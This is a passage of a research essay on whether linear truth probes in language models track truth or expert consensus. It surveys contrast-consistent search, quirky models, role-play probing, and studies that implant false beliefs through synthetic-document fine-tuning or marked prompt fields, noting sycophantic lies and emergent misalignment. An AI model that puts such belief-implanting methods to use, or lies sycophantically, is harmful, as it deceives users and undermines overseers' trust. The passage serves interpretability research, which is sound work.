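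An experimenter could use that difference to test for an acceptance variable, by checking whether a probe's outputs for pairs of opposite statements that nobody can yet prove add up to about 1 or are both low. The probe's outputs would need to be calibrated. Low scores for both statements would also fit a Source variable, since careful writers are silent on such questions too. Testing statements that specialists confidently assert but nobody has formalised would help to separate the two variables.

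### Questions that nobody can check

Most questions people want to ask a model have no quick check. Whether training on code, proofs and forecasts makes a model's answers to those questions more truthful depends on which rule it learns, and several rules would give perfect scores on the checked questions. The model might answer by T everywhere, or it might answer by T, or by what the checker will accept, on questions that look like mathematics or programming and by S on history and nutrition. Theorem 5.2 gives no reason to expect either outcome.

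Simplicity is an argument for the hopeful outcome. If a model already uses one variable to decide what is true in several checked subjects, using that variable everywhere might be simpler than maintaining a boundary between subjects. But pre-training has already taught the model to predict fairly well what experts would say about nutrition, and no reward discourages it from relying on those predictions. Experiments are needed to show which consideration is stronger, and Friedl and colleagues hope to see studies of how honest behaviour carries over from easy questions to hard ones.

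An experiment could reward checked answers in several subjects, then test the model on a held-out subject in which the experimenter knows that specialists have made a mistake. If the model's own evidence contradicts the specialists there, answering by T and answering by S would give different results. But the experimenter has to know the right answers to score the test, so every test question must be one that somebody can check. A model might treat those questions as checkable too, and still repeat the specialists on questions that nobody can check.

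## Searching activations for what a model takes to be true

To train an ordinary probe, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false. A method that found a model's Truth variable without labels could be used on much harder statements. Collin Burns's method uses logic to look for this variable, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a well-informed writer's opinions follow the same logic, so the method could find those instead.

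### Finding a consistent direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, without their answers. The researchers turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run the model on both and record its activations at the last token of each.

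The two sets of activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns what remains into a number between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ for its output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all questions, of

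[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation must. The second is the confidence loss, which prevents a probe from getting a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for every statement.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
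| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in the top row, and compares the result with one half. But a probe that gives 1 to every false text and 0 to every true one also has zero loss. Statisticians face the same label swapping when they grade writers without an answer key. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so CCS could never score below 50%. They also suggested using conjunctions to choose the right labelling without labelled examples. A swapped probe would call "A and B" true whenever it called either part true, although the conjunction is true only if both parts are.

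On average across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, so they had not just learned something specific to the reviews.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions answered wrongly. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations therefore seem to be a better guide to the right answers than its outputs. However, starting with correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the drop may have been caused by the unusual prompt rather than by the wrong answers.

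Consistency may not explain much of the method's success. Burns and colleagues also took the difference between the two activations in each pair and used a standard technique, principal component analysis (PCA), to find the direction along which these differences vary most. PCA does not use consistency, but it still reached 70.1%.

### Why any feature can be consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot identify truth. Take any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss on every question is

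[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The first term cancels to zero, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero, so no probe can have a lower loss. This probe answers yes to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Paris in Japan?" because both have 14 letters.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between. Suppose we take any probe and, on any set of questions, replace both outputs with one minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The probe's answers to those questions flip, but its loss stays the same. The proof uses a corrected confidence loss, which treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. So for any probe and any set of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same loss as the original.

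The theorems don't show that training would find such a probe. A linear probe can only read what the activations contain, and a model may not represent whether a question has an even number of letters. In practice, CCS tends to find whichever feature is most prominent once the difference between "Yes" and "No" has been removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes this feature is knowledge, which it may not be. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, which fits the explanation that CCS finds the most prominent feature.

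### The expert called Alice

To test how easily CCS probes learn an unintended feature, Farquhar and colleagues had the language model Chinchilla classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, then trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy.

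A more realistic version introduced a character called Alice. According to the prompt, she is an expert on film reviews, and everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. Alice's verdict, which the researchers had picked at random, followed each review, and the model's own verdict came after hers. CCS and the other unsupervised methods now recovered Alice's verdict instead of the sentiment of the review. Probes trained with labels still recovered the sentiment, so the activations still contained it. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions showed this pattern clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

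Alice is a fair stand-in for the most reliable writer, since the prompt describes her as one. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for the result. The probe may only detect whether the final verdict uses the same word as Alice's, "positive" or "negative".

Following Alice may also be consistent with T, because an expert's verdict is evidence. Suppose the review alone makes the odds 19 to 1 that it is positive, and Alice is right 95% of the time. If she calls it negative, the odds fall to even. A model that treats the prompt as true should therefore move its estimate a long way towards her verdict.

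A third version avoids both problems. The model had to sort short texts by topic, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was about a company. It described her as an anti-capitalist who deliberately gave wrong answers about companies, but it did not include her answer to the final question. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer on these texts and did well on the others. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so both the right answer and Alice's could apparently be read from the activations, and which one a probe found depended on chance. PCA mostly found the right topic.

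### Experts are consistent too

The views of real experts are a more serious alternative to the truth than Alice's strange opinions about companies. Consider the question "Do humans have 48 chromosomes?" A probe that represents the view of a biologist in 1940 has zero loss, with p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0, and so does a probe that represents the truth, with p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1.

Adding more rules of logic would not help much, because a careful expert's opinions satisfy any rule that a careful reasoner follows. The same biologist believed that a human egg carries 24 chromosomes, that the total is even and that it is not 46, and these beliefs are consistent with one another.

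The confidence loss can even be lower for a probe that represents the expert's belief than for one that represents T. Suppose a model has read some raw cell counts and puts the probability of 48 at 30%. A probe that outputs T exactly has p⁺ = 0.3 and p⁻ = 0.7, so its loss is 0.09. A probe that represents the confident biologist's belief has a loss of zero.

On questions where experts say nothing, the advantage reverses. For example, S is close to zero for both answers to whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. A probe that outputs S then has a loss of about 1, while one that outputs T gives each answer 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25. Such questions could count against a Source variable, but not against a variable that represents which answer an expert would choose if forced, because that variable gives opposite values to "Yes" and "No".

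### Choosing from a short list

Burns expected that a large model might represent both its own view and a human's, and proposed a way to choose between them. The proposal depends on a guess that a model computes only a few truth-like features for a typical statement. It might often be useful to represent whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would. Researchers could find all these features by running CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new probe to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Burns usually imagined that one to three bits would then be enough to pick out the model's own view from two to eight candidates. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, might be manageable.

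If the only candidates are the model's view and a human's, the experimenter can ask questions that the model can answer but no human can. The feature for the human's view should give each answer about 50%, while the feature for the model's view should strongly favor one. A feature for the view of a simulated dishonest AI could also strongly favor one answer. To distinguish it from the model's view, Burns suggested checking which candidate is associated with activations that better predict where the two disagree, because a liar has to keep track of its lies.

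One reader of the proposal asked whether text prediction would lead a model to represent the truth or the worldview of the best generally accurate authors. Burns thought the worldview was the likely result by default in many settings, but that in some the truth would help to predict the text. The question matters because a selection method can find a Truth variable only if the model has one.

Another reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, so a feature that represents human opinion could be confident too. Burns replied that the experimenter can restrict the questions to those on which people have no opinion, and the reader agreed that this might work. The same reply works for experts, who say nothing on plenty of questions. A probe chosen this way could then be used on questions the experts have got wrong, as long as it reads the same variable in both cases.

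A third objection was that the list could be very long. Suppose a model has a separate axis in its activations for each of d unrelated facts, and negating a fact reverses its sign on that axis. Adding the axes together, each with a plus or minus sign, gives 2ᵈ possible directions, or 8 for three facts and over 10³⁰ for a hundred. Each direction gives opposite values to a fact and its negation. The critic did not think real models store facts this way, but thought they probably have axes for groups of claims, such as those that one political party accepts and the other rejects.

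Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that the list of candidates would be short. They argue that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people is useful for predicting internet text. Choosing between T and S might still be easy if they were the last two candidates, but researchers would first have to eliminate all the others.

### Harder tests for unsupervised methods

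More recently, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on the base versions of Llama 3.1, which are only pre-trained. They also tested easy-to-hard methods, which train a probe on easy questions with known answers and apply it to harder ones. They argue that earlier studies made the task too easy. In those studies, truth was usually the most prominent feature, true and false answers were equally common, and every question had an answer the model could give.

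Canavan and colleagues first added distracting features to school maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. In one version, a character in the prompt agreed with a solution chosen at random, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The character's opinion was the most distracting of the three, as the experiments with Alice would suggest.

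They also used LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The labels record each statement's accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined the outputs of many PCA probes, but these did not reliably avoid the wrong feature in a similar test on offensive comments. Political leaning is close to what one political camp would assert, though not quite the same.

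Unbalanced training data also caused problems. In a task that required telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, only one method achieved an AUROC above 0.75 when 99% or all of the training sequences were safe. That method, an easy-to-hard probe trained on comparisons between numbers, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance did not always hurt. CCS and PCA did at least as well when every maths solution in training was wrong as when half were. But anyone searching for experts' mistakes would have very unbalanced data, because experts are right about most of what they assert.

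The last test is the most relevant to Burns's proposal. Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths solutions with political value judgements that have no factual answer, on which a good method should be uncertain. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. A method equally confident about both would get 50%, and none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60%. One method, which repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples, marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Under Burns's selection test, confidence on questions that humans cannot answer counts as a sign of the model's own knowledge, but these methods were also confident on questions that have no factual answer.

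Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They used ensembles of probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth. They also combined unsupervised training on hard questions with labels for easy ones, so that the labels would rule out irrelevant features. Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. They did not test richer consistency rules, which might still work.

Labels for easy questions can rule out a feature such as political leaning, which gives wrong answers to some of those questions, but not expert consensus, because experts get them right.

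### Alice and Bob

Probes trained with labels usually perform better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether such probes can find the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets. Each resulting model answers correctly when the prompt names Alice and makes systematic errors when the prompt names Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78.

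They trained probes on prompts that named Alice, and tested them on prompts that named Bob. They reported the results as the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three quantities are AUROC scores against the correct answers. The ceiling comes from a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. In a harder test, researchers trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best type scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

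CCS did worse, recovering 54% of the gap in the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions. It needs no labels for training, so Mallen and colleagues could also train it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, but this lowered the figure to 15%.

The experiment does rule out the explanation that the probes only learned to predict the model's output. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could have learned either. On Bob's prompts the two differ, and the probes mostly gave the correct answer. They did so most reliably in the middle layers, since probes on later layers sometimes gave the model's output instead.

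However, the probes could have learned what Alice would say. Alice is always right in these datasets, so "the correct answer" and "Alice's answer" are the same label for every question, whoever the prompt names. In the earlier notation, she is a writer for whom a is 1 and b is 0. A network that computes Alice's answer on every prompt and then overrides it when the prompt names Bob would produce the same 89%.

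Several of the datasets ask for the character's opinion, as in "Does Bob think that Lima is in the Northern hemisphere?" The correct answer depends on what Bob thinks, but Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by geography, and the best type of probe recovered 92% of the gap on this dataset in the harder test. So on these prompts the probe tracked either the geographical fact or Alice's opinion of it, rather than the truth of the sentence as written.

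Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts. When tested on Alice's prompts, these probes did not follow the model's output either. This is further evidence that some of what the model represents stays the same whoever the prompt names. But it also suggests that a probe can learn a mistaken writer's answers and keep producing them when the prompt names someone else, so stability across prompts is not a reliable sign of truth.

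The experiment would be more informative if Alice had a systematic error of her own. The experimenter could leave the questions she gets wrong out of the probe's training and then test the probe on them. Provided the activations still contained the correct answer, the probe would give that answer if it tracked truth and Alice's answer if it tracked her opinion.

### One truth direction or several

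Models seem to have several truth directions, some more general than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* draws its evidence for this mainly from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within works of fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

This dataset counts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although Frodo never existed. A well-informed writer would assert the sentence, so the success with fiction fits the source reading well. It is weak evidence, though, because most readers would take the sentence as a claim about the novel, and that claim is true.

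The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In expectation-inverted lies, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as the lies because the user expected false ones. On this second kind, a probe should have scored near 0 if it still tracked truth and near 1 if it tracked what the user expected. A score of 0.55 fits neither, so the instruction seems to have disrupted whatever the probe was detecting.

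A probe trained on all kinds of statements at once did well on each kind, including both kinds of lie. The researchers then removed this probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to each other, and each separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy in every domain. After removing the shared directions, the researchers could still find others that worked in a single domain but were close to chance in the rest.

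The weights of any one probe therefore probably mix several directions, so a model could have both a Truth variable and a Source variable. But the researchers fitted all these directions to statements on which T and S agree, so the number of directions doesn't show whether some track T and others track S.

Schouten and colleagues placed premises before a statement and showed that the preceding text also matters. In a further experiment, they shifted the model's activations for a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", along the direction that a probe had found, and measured whether a related conclusion, such as "The children are wet", moved along the same direction. The results suggest that these directions are one of several mechanisms the model uses to draw conclusions from what it has read.

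We would expect this of a variable that represents beliefs, but it does not show whose beliefs they are, since an expert who believed the premise would also accept the conclusion. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to separate a model's beliefs from commonly held ones, and consider their results useful either way. They also describe work by Zhu and colleagues in which linear probes on short stories could detect both what the main character believed and what was actually the case. In a story, the text can show that the character is wrong, but text about the real world rarely identifies experts' mistakes in this way.

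### What transfer and steering can show

Researchers usually give two reasons for thinking that a direction represents truth. A probe trained on one dataset works on another (transfer), and moving the activations along the direction changes the model's answers (steering).

Transfer between datasets is good evidence that a probe doesn't rely on a feature of one dataset, such as its wording. But the best-informed writers are right about the test statements in all of these datasets, so a probe that reads a Source variable should transfer just as well. A failure to transfer doesn't prove that there is no shared direction, because the probe trained on all domains shows that one can exist even when probes trained on single domains miss it.

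Steering shows whether a model uses a direction in its activations. Marks and Tegmark, for example, steered LLaMA-13B into labeling true statements FALSE. Lowering a Truth variable would produce this result if the model chose labels by its own estimate of what is true, but so would lowering a Source variable if it chose them by what an expert would assert.

The directions that probes find also don't always steer a model well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested this on 1,024 factual questions with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measuring the log of the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of a wrong one. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, increasing the ratio itself by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be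 a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model says. A general probe might then be useful for monitoring a model but not for changing its answers.

Refining these two tests can't fix the problem with the labels. As long as every label matches both the truth and expert consensus, a probe that reads T and a probe that reads S will get the same score. Steering has the same problem when researchers judge it by whether the model's answers move towards the labels.

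In practice, labels may even slightly favour the Source variable. Suppose a test set labels 1,000 statements by expert opinion, the experts are wrong about five of them, and a model has enough evidence to identify the errors. A perfect truth probe would then score 99.5% and a perfect source probe 100%. A researcher looking for truth who kept the higher-scoring probe would keep the source probe, and would count the truth probe's correct answers on the five statements that distinguish the two as mistakes.

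## Role-play and implanted facts as tests

Researchers have two ways to create statements where the truth differs from what someone believes. One is to have a model play a historical figure whose mistaken beliefs are known. The other is to train a model on thousands of documents that all assert the same falsehood. Both change what the model says, and a probe can show whether the model's internal variable changes too.

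### Fifteen characters and their mistakes

Charles Darwin would have agreed that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so a variable that represents truth should be low for both, even while a model is playing Darwin. A variable that represents the character's beliefs should be high only for the claim about the aether.

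*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this with 15 characters. Ten are historical figures, including Thucydides, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five are general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 "era-believed" statements, which the character would have accepted but which are false by present knowledge, and 120 "era-false" statements on matching topics, which the character would have rejected. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

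The researchers induced the characters in four ways:

- A prompt described the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 short questions and answers gave biographical facts without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- A longer procedure called character training taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview, then trained it on introspective self-descriptions in the character's voice.

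For comparison, they also used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. After this training, 6% of Llama's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none.

The role-play itself worked. When asked who it was, Llama answered in character 100% of the time with the prompt and 98% of the time after fine-tuning on answers, but only 50% of the time after fine-tuning on the biographical facts.

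### How far the probe moved

The researchers trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled the output so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction.

The researchers also ran two behavioural tests. In the first, after the model made a false claim, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The researchers counted how often the model stood by the claim. In the second, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, and they counted how often the model reasoned from it.

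| Training | Shift of false statements towards 1 | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts are only roughly comparable. The figure for character training appears to measure how far era-believed statements moved relative to era-false ones, at an earlier layer than the one used for emergent misalignment. At the later layer, this relative movement was +0.20 after character training and −0.03 after fine-tuning on answers. The shift for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while its behavioural rates cover 13 kinds of false statement.

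After fine-tuning on answers, era-believed statements averaged 0.43 on the rescaled probe, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the character would have accepted. The models stood by those true statements 65% of the time but by the era-believed ones 14% of the time, although the character believed both. They often gave up a claim while staying in character. In a sample conversation from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a model playing Darwin says that the aether exists and, when challenged, replies "I confess I am no physicist".

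Prompting had a less obvious effect. On the probe's original scale, it lowered the score of every kind of statement. Simple truths fell by 2.38, era-false statements by 1.88, and era-believed statements by only 0.91. So the character's mistakes scored higher relative to other statements, but the prompt did not make them look true. Biographical facts had a similar effect, and most of it remained when the researchers used facts about the other 14 characters. The effect therefore seems to come more from a general historical setting than from any one person's opinions.

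Character training is a partial exception. It also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Llama seems to have begun to adopt the character's view of the world, though the effect on the probe was smaller in Qwen 3 8B.

### Whose beliefs this rules out

The models do represent what an era believed. A second probe, trained to separate era-believed from era-false statements, was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003.

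That near-zero figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The truth probe's scores are more informative, and they show almost no difference between falsehoods the character would have endorsed and those it would not. On the probe's original scale, the first group averaged −1.10 and the second −0.97, while true statements the character would have accepted averaged +0.41.

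So in ordinary role-play, the probed variable does not represent the character's beliefs, but it could still represent what today's best-informed writer would assert. Four claims about Darwin's world illustrate this.

| Claim | Darwin | A specialist today | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aether carries light | Accepts | Rejects | False |
| The Sun orbits the Earth | Rejects | Rejects | False |
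| Species evolve by natural selection | Accepts | Accepts | True |
| The continents drift | Rejects | Accepts | True |

Darwin's column differs from the facts in two rows, but the specialist's never does, because the researchers asked for claims that are false "by modern scientific/historical consensus". T and S are both low for the aether and both high for continental drift. The experiment therefore rules out a variable for the beliefs of the voiced character and one for the beliefs of the best-informed writer of the character's time. It does not rule out a Source variable for the present.

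### When the variable follows the speaker

Even the narrower conclusion fails for some kinds of role-play. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B whole conversations and then probed its activations on yes-or-no questions. In one conversation, an AI system discusses its own consciousness, and in another, an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

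Lampinen and colleagues also trained the probe on a conversation in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model gives wrong answers on purpose, so that the probe would learn the true answer rather than the one a conversation calls for. The probe continued to rank the right answers to general science questions higher throughout both conversations. On questions about the topic of the conversation, however, it came to rank the wrong answers higher. Gemma had not written these conversations, so reading a script was enough to reverse the ranking.

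A script in which a chatbot calls itself a god is no evidence that it is one and would not change an expert's mind, so neither T nor S should reverse. In another script, two AI systems argue about whether they are conscious, and the factuality scores swung back and forth during the argument. These scores seem to reflect a variable for what the current speaker would say. The effect was much weaker when the text was presented as a science fiction story.

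Emergent misalignment raises a similar problem. Bad medical advice contains no evidence about the Holocaust and no report that historians have changed their views of it. But after models were trained on such advice, false statements denying well-documented atrocities moved 0.29 of the way towards the true end of the probe's scale. Training may have damaged the model's estimate of the truth, or the probe may partly measure what the assistant is now inclined to assert. The behavioural tests can't settle which, because these models also stood by plain factual errors at high rates, which suggests a general tendency not to back down.

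### Writing a falsehood into the training text

A model playing Darwin has still read modern textbooks, and its role gives it no reason to doubt them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, changed what the model had read. They chose 24 false claims of four kinds:

- Nine were egregious, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.
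- Five were subtle, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Five concerned events before the model's training data ended, such as an invented result for a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas.
- Five concerned later events, about which the model had read nothing.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote a description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model used this description to generate 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them. They compared the result with a persuasive prompt and a method that edits the model's weights directly. The editing method mostly failed.

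Across the 24 claims, the models trained on the documents usually relied on the implanted falsehood in related tasks. One claim was that professional bakers heat their ovens to 450°F for cakes, about 100°F too hot, and the tasks for that model included programming a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Except on some of the egregious claims, the models also kept to the falsehood through a four-turn debate and after being told that they had just learned something false. Longer reasoning made little difference. In tests on Qwen 3 32B, a reasoning model, no more than 10% of answers switched between the true and false claims partway through.

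Slocum and colleagues then applied a truth probe, trained on unrelated general knowledge, to the true and false versions of each claim. In most cases the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. The persuasive prompt had much the same effect on the probe's results, though models given only the prompt often abandoned the claim under pressure.

A prompt could reverse the probe here but not in the role-play study. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different statements and probe formats. But the prompt here presented a claim as a fact, while the role-play prompt asked the model to speak as someone who believed a claim. Only the prompt here gives a reader any reason to change their mind. It also reports what authorities supposedly say, so a Source variable could respond to it too.

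### The claims that resisted

Egregious claims were the hardest to implant, and the standard probe was least likely to reverse on them. When Slocum and colleagues showed the models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely, the models generally did not choose the false one for these claims. A model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but could recognise it as wrong when asked to find errors in a text.

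A stricter probe found traces of the truth in more cases. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics, labelling each statement by whether it was really true, and tested it on the remaining one. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but failed on all five about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

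The stricter probe may have detected some falsehoods from the way the synthetic documents presented them, rather than from the model's disbelief. These documents use words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and part of the probe's direction responds to whether something is normal or unusual.

The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. This explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Both readings predict this pattern, since experts usually reject the claims that the model rates as improbable.

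### Four accounts of the same people

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, controlled the style of the documents more closely. They wrote four collections about the people who use AI assistants, based on the same 1,625 everyday situations. Most users want to help others in the first collection, exploit others in the second, pursue their own legitimate goals in the third, and simply finish the task in the fourth. Each collection contained 12,358 training documents, and each document had a counterpart in each of the other three with the same task, genre and outline.

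Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-32B on each collection. They had fitted a truth direction to the original model using statements about cities and Spanish words, and they applied it unchanged to all four copies. In each copy, the claims from its own collection lay further towards "true" than the claims from the other three collections. The result also held when they negated the claims.

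Each collection gives a different motive as the most common, so at most one can be right. The direction therefore favours a false claim in at least three copies. Style is unlikely to explain this because the documents were matched, and refitting the probe can't explain it because the direction came from the original model.

The models also acted on what they had read. In one game, the model has $10 and can send some of it to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return part of it. The model that had read about exploitative users sent $0.08 to a person with a record of returning little, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. In a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the difference was smaller but in the same direction.

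### Two explanations of the shift

These models may have revised their estimate of the truth because thousands of documents reported the claim. Alternatively, the variable may have stood for what trusted sources assert all along, and training changed what those sources asserted. Testimony raises S directly, and it also raises T if the model treats the sources' assertions as evidence, so a shift in the expected direction fits both explanations.

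How large a shift the documents justify depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a model puts the odds of a claim at one to a million, and each of 40,000 documents multiplies the odds by 1.001. If the documents are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the claim becomes almost certain. But a language model wrote all of them from one description, so a careful reader would count them as one piece of evidence. Even if that evidence multiplied the odds by 100, they would still be only one to ten thousand.

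Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama to rate the documents, and it judged those on most topics to be highly synthetic. It could recognise this warning sign, but apparently did not discount the documents during training. Slocum and colleagues also changed the documents in ways that should have mattered to a careful reader, and measured the effects on what the models said, not on a probe's output.

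| Change to the training text | Expected effect on T | Expected effect on S | Observed effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing credible people and institutions | Smaller rise | Smaller rise | Almost none |
| Starting each document with a warning that it is false | Little or no rise | Little or no rise | Weaker belief in egregious claims only |
| Using chats in which the model must pretend the claim is true | No rise | No rise | No belief once the instruction was gone |

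The two middle columns match, so none of these changes could have distinguished the two readings. The first two results fit neither reading well, since a model that weighed its sources well would have responded more strongly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a source's record affects how well a model stores its claims, but their model had first learned which source was reliable, whereas Slocum and colleagues changed only how credible the documents looked.

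A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning stores a repeated claim almost regardless of who makes it, unless the text marks the claim as pretence. Either kind of variable could then draw on the altered memory, since even a Truth variable can be wrong. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how a model comes to accept a claim than about what the probed variable represents.

Training can even teach a model to accept whatever claim appears in a marked field of its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims. Before each document, the field stated the document's claim. When the field contained a new false claim, the trained model answered simple questions as if it were true, without mentioning the prompt, 86% of the time, compared with 9% before training.

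Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's activations into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. False claims in the field made these words appear in the original model, but in the trained model the words appeared no more strongly than they did for true claims.

This looks like a variable that follows a source, since the model had seen no documents about the new claims. But every training document agreed with the field, so a model that estimates truth from a source's record would also rely on it. The belief was weaker than in models trained on documents about the specific claim, particularly when the claim was egregious and the user pushed back.

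### What background knowledge adds

Egregious claims such as the false law of gravity were harder to implant than the false result in Kansas, so the variable does not just follow the latest documents. Older knowledge clearly affects it too, but this could be knowledge of what experts say or of evidence that bears on the claim.

Jupiter illustrates the difference. It is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, the length of a planet's year is proportional to its distance raised to the power 1.5, so Jupiter's year should last

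5.2^1.5 ≈ 11.9 Earth years

This is what astronomers observe. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the year would be proportional to the distance squared, and Jupiter's would last

5.2² ≈ 27 Earth years

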